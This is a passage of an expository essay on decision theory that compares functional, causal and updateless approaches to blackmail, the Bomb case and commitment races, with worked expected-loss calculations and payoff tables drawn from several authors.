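Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He doesn't think this average adequately tests a decision theory, because it depends on which choices people face as well as how they choose. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them, and by that test an agent who pays the blackmailer does better than one who refuses.

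He does think it makes sense to ask what rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize the agent's lifetime utility. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody were out to punish FDT agents by offering them only bad options, the engineer should build in a different rule.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes the related point that a criterion for judging acts may differ from the best procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that people who follow FDT get more utility over their lives, which is a claim about procedures. None of the three theories would work well as a procedure, because nobody can carry out the calculations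 at every moment, and rough rules of thumb work better. Which theory he would want his child to follow also depends on the world she lives in, and if people there burned FDT agents at the stake, he would prefer that she follow any other theory.

Demski replied that "gets the most utility" can mean having the highest expected utility according to the prior, the standard he applied to Bomb. He also argued that CDT and EDT agents would often choose to switch to FDT for later problems, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is an advantage for FDT, but a CDT agent would adopt a policy of refusing only against blackmailers who have not yet made their forecasts.

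Both sides want a theory that performs well, so we can't use that requirement to choose between them. In a co-written post, Clifton claims more generally that principles requiring our ways of deciding to "perform well" give little guidance about what to do.

### What makes a test fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. This excludes problems in which someone punishes agents merely for following a particular theory.

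Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If an outcome depends on the agent's behaviour whenever that behaviour is evidence about it, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that blackmail and Newcomb's problem are both unfair, because the outcome depends partly on a forecast that the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading of "fair" that favours FDT in many problems, but he calls it "very special and peculiar".

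In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends the distinction using Schwarz's case of the man whose father followed FDT and had children. Heighn considers the case unfair because it specifies the father's theory, so only a son who follows FDT has to worry about never having existed. If the case specified a father who followed CDT instead, sons who follow CDT would be at a disadvantage. In Heighn's fair version, each father follows the same theory as his son, so sons who follow FDT have children and live miserably, while those who follow CDT don't exist.

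The disagreement here is again about whose results count. Any follower of CDT who faces the choice already exists, and he is happier without children. CDT does worse only if we also count the sons who were never born, just as refusing does better only if we count the people who never received a threat.

Demski suggests defining fairness with decision trees in which only chance and a single player move. The player may be unable to tell some of her positions apart. In these trees, no one can reward or punish a theory. UDT picks the strategy that is best for the whole tree, even if it is not best in every subgame. But chance moves in such a tree cannot depend on the player's strategy, so to represent our case we would have to draw the blackmailer's forecast as a move by the victim, at a position she cannot distinguish from a real threat. Schwarz would reject this representation because he is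 sure that he is real.

### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Suppose that a share r of blackmailers are unresponsive and threaten everyone, while the rest behave as before. The victim cannot tell which kind she has met. A payer then receives a threat with probability r + 0.99(1 − r), and a refuser with probability r + 0.01(1 − r). Their expected losses are:

Policy of paying: 10 × (0.99 + 0.01r) = 9.9 + 0.1r

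Policy of refusing: 100 × (0.01 + 0.99r) = 1 + 99r

Refusing is the better policy only if r is below 8.9/98.9, or about 9 per cent.

| Share unresponsive | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Chance that a blackmailer who threatens a refuser is unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.90 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.90 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 5% | 9.91 | 5.95 | 84% |
| 9% | 9.91 | 9.91 | 91% |
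| 20% | 9.92 | 20.80 | 96% |

Unresponsive blackmailers make little difference to payers, nearly all of whom would be threatened anyway, but a large difference to refusers, whose only advantage is that blackmailers usually leave them alone.

To choose a policy, the victim needs to know how often refusers receive threats. This is easy to overlook when a case mentions only how rarely threatened people refuse. The blogger omnizoid describes a blackmailer who demands a dollar and has a one in a googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) of picking somebody who won't give in. Heighn notes that this could be because he predicts people extremely well, or because he threatens everyone and almost everyone gives in. FDT recommends refusing in the first case and paying in the second, so the victim can't choose a policy from the refusal rate alone.

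At r = 5 per cent, refusing is still the better policy, but a refuser who receives a threat probably faces a blackmailer who would have threatened her whatever her policy. Out of every 10,000 encounters between refusers and blackmailers, 500 involve an unresponsive blackmailer, who always makes a threat. The other 9,500 involve a responsive one, who makes a threat in 95 of them. The probability that her blackmailer is unresponsive is therefore 500/595, or 84 per cent. In that case, she loses 90 more by refusing than she would by paying.

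An updateless agent believes this and would bet on it at those odds, but it doesn't change her response to the threat, because she already took such encounters into account when choosing her policy. Refusing leaves her 8.9 better off on average against a responsive blackmailer and 90 worse off against an unresponsive one. If 95 per cent of blackmailers are responsive and 5 per cent are not, she gains 8.46 and loses 4.50 on average.

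If she compared the policies again using 84 per cent instead of 5 as the chance that the blackmailer is unresponsive, she would expect to lose about 10 by paying and about 84 by refusing, so she would pay. But the 84 per cent figure applies only to a refuser. For a payer, a threat is hardly any evidence about the blackmailer, so the chance that he is unresponsive remains about 5 per cent, which makes refusing the better policy again. She would keep switching between the two policies unless she either judged both from her position before the threat or, like a CDT agent, held the forecast fixed.

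If she could tell in advance which blackmailers were unresponsive and pay only those, her expected loss would fall from 5.95 to 1.45 (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1). But if responsive blackmailers could pass themselves off as unresponsive, paying everyone who seemed unresponsive would cost as much as paying everyone.

### Which prior to judge from

MacAskill objects to judging choices by the prior. Suppose a person used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He argues that judging by her prior would absurdly require her to choose avocado. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what she learns. By her prior, the best policy is to taste both and then eat whichever she likes better, so she eats hummus.

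The same applies to most of what a blackmail victim might learn. Suppose she once thought that 2 per cent of blackmailers were unresponsive, then reads a reliable survey that puts the share at 30 per cent. Refusing is much better at 2 per cent (a loss of 2.98, against 9.90 for paying), but paying is much better at 30 per cent (a loss of 9.93, against 30.70 for refusing). If she would always have trusted such a survey, her original policy can include an instruction to pay once a survey reports 30 per cent. Defenders of updatelessness say that learning in general works this way, and that the agent takes in the news fully and responds as her earlier self would have wanted.

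The difficulty is with news that her earlier self would have handled badly. Suppose that at twenty she thought the police invented such surveys. She would then have chosen a policy of refusing regardless of the survey's results. If she follows that policy at fifty, she accepts exposure because of an opinion she no longer holds. At twenty she might also never have thought of unresponsive blackmailers, and so had no policy for them.

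She could judge her policies from a later point, after reading the survey but before receiving the threat. This seems sensible, but she needs a reason to choose that point. If she also updates on the threat and holds the forecast fixed, she will pay. If she goes back as far as possible, she will be using the beliefs of a child, or of someone who has not yet learned anything about the world.

Sometimes there was no earlier moment when the agent knew the rules but not the outcome. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent had already looked up that digit when she heard the rules. If she should pay because she would have agreed to the game beforehand, "beforehand" must refer to a state of mind she never had.

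As a compromise, she could update on what she works out by reasoning but not on what she observes. She would then keep her money once she had calculated the digit, and would still refuse the blackmailer. But the line between the two is hard to draw, because her expectations of a blackmailer may come partly from observing people and partly from thinking about his incentives.

Which policy is better depends only on her prior views about the size of the losses, the accuracy of the forecasts and the share of unresponsive blackmailers. How likely she thought it was that anybody would discover her secret makes no difference. If she originally put the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss under each policy is a thousandth of what it would be if discovery were certain, so the same policy is still better.

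### Taking the box with the bomb

In Bomb, the agent sees a bomb in Left. Taking Left would burn her to death, and taking Right would cost her $100. In the version used here, the predictor has predicted what she would do on seeing the bomb. A policy of taking Right costs her $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left kills her once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise costs her nothing. As Heighn calculates, Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

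Most people still think it absurd to take Left with the bomb in plain view. Demski compares the agent's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then calls it a bad bet. Heighn answers that the decision occurs twice, once in the predictor's simulation and once in the agent's head. Heighn argues that if Guaranteed Payoffs applies at all, it should apply the first time, when choosing Left means the agent almost certainly lives and pays nothing. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also defends Left, arguing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure.

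The comparison with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost usually has no decision left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who could leave without paying a debt. Many people think that such a gambler should pay, but this may be a moral judgement, as may the view that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver. The agent in Bomb has no creditor, since she is the last person in the universe.

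A commenter on MacAskill's essay raises a further problem for UDT. Suppose the simulated agent also sees a bomb, so the agent cannot tell whether she is real, and she cares only about herself. If she is a simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot derive this choice from her selfish values, because it requires a utility function over whole histories of the world, which cannot single out one of two copies as "me". Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, but, as the first points out, she did not bind herself.

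Several readers doubt the stated error rate and say it is far more likely that the note is a lie or that the agent is wrong about the predictor. This doubt has the same effect as allowing for unresponsive blackmailers. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in every Left box. A policy of taking Left then kills her in about one case in a billion, so it is better than losing $100 only if she values her life at less than $100 billion. If the chance of fraud is one in a million, the limit is $100 million. An agent who meant to take Left and then saw a bomb should be almost certain that the predictor was a fraud.

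So an updateless agent with ordinary doubts could well take Right. A defender of FDT can add that readers find Left absurd partly because they cannot set these doubts aside. But MacAskill stipulates the error rate, and if the agent is certain of it, her policy still requires her to take Left and burn. Doubts about tiny probabilities also cannot explain why critics object to refusing our blackmailer, who errs one time in a hundred.

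### When the blackmailer commits as well

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* presents a model, which he credits to Yudkowsky, in which both the blackmailer and the victim choose a policy. A baron has had an affair with a countess and could demand money for his silence, although exposure would ruin them both. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
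| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron acts after the countess, so he can commit to a policy that sets his response to each of her possible actions. He has four such policies, and she chooses her best action against each.

| His tactic | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
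| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0, 0 |

The baron therefore commits himself to the first tactic, blackmail. It doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, because he expects the countess to pay. Armstrong says the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage", meaning he chooses his tactic knowing that she will treat it as a fixed fact. They can't both be in this position towards each other, but the countess's brother, an archduke, could be in it towards the baron. He could then protect her by promising to shoot the baron if he tries blackmail.

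The countess could also protect herself by committing first. If the baron knows she will never pay, revealing the affair gives him −100 and silence gives him 0, so he stays silent.

| | She can still pay | She has committed herself to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| He has committed himself to blackmail | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| He has made no commitment | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Whoever visibly commits first gets the better result, and if both commit, each gets the worst result in this table. (She would do even worse if she paid and he exposed her anyway, but these commitments never lead to that.) If he cannot see whether she has committed, he gains on average by threatening as long as he thinks the chance that she has is below 1 in 11. At 1 in 11, his expected gain equals his expected loss (10 × 10/11 = 100 × 1/11).

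One of Armstrong's readers summed this up as "Who precommits first wins." Another replied that nobody precommits first if the agents' source code determines their actions. Each agent already has a strategy, and the outcome depends on whether the other can discover it.

A more elaborate suggestion from the same discussion is that the countess should refuse anyone who would leave a committed refuser alone, and pay those who would threaten her regardless. But this gives a responsive blackmailer a reason to become unresponsive. The suggestion therefore adds that she should also refuse anyone who became unresponsive, or whom somebody else made unresponsive, in order to exploit people who pay. To apply this rule, she needs to know the blackmailer's history as well as his present behaviour. The value of r is also no longer fixed, because it depends on how victims respond.

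If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to commit before learning much about the other. A countess who discovers that the baron has already committed will want to pay, and he can exploit this. Even thinking carefully about his likely strategy might persuade her to give in. Decision theorists call this problem a commitment race.

Two updateless agents can both lose such a race. Suppose the baron thinks that 5 per cent of victims never pay, so that committing himself to blackmail is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him. Suppose the countess thinks that 5 per cent of blackmailers are unresponsive, and otherwise faces the odds in our running case. Refusing is then her better policy, as we saw. Each follows the best policy by their own prior, but each belongs to the 5 per cent that the other considered unlikely, and both lose 100. Greater ability might help agents avoid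 such collisions, as some people hope, but it also gives each side more ways to gain at the other's expense.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses games in which the players first make commitments and then act. An unconditional commitment by one player can lead to a better equilibrium by ruling out some threats. It cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Players can achieve cooperation there with conditional commitments, each promising to cooperate if the other does, but they then have to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical. The baron would also gain nothing from such a bargain, since he would give up his chance of gaining 10.

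Another approach tries to make collisions less harmful. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) starts from the problem that a game may have several equilibria and nobody can reliably predict which one the players will reach. It looks for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player better off however they would have played it. For example, the players might promise to play a "token game" instead and check afterwards that everyone kept the promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies the idea to joint binding commitments. One of its examples builds on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, but each outcome is better for both players than its counterpart in the original. If people play games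 with the same structure in the same way, both players gain, whatever they believe about each other.

The structure has to stay the same because a milder penalty can change how people play. If the baron and the countess each lost 50 from exposure instead of 100, he would expect to gain by threatening whenever he thought the chance of a refusal was below 1 in 6, instead of 1 in 11, so she might face more threats. Even a safe improvement makes collisions less harmful but no less frequent, and both sides have to accept it before either has committed to anything else.
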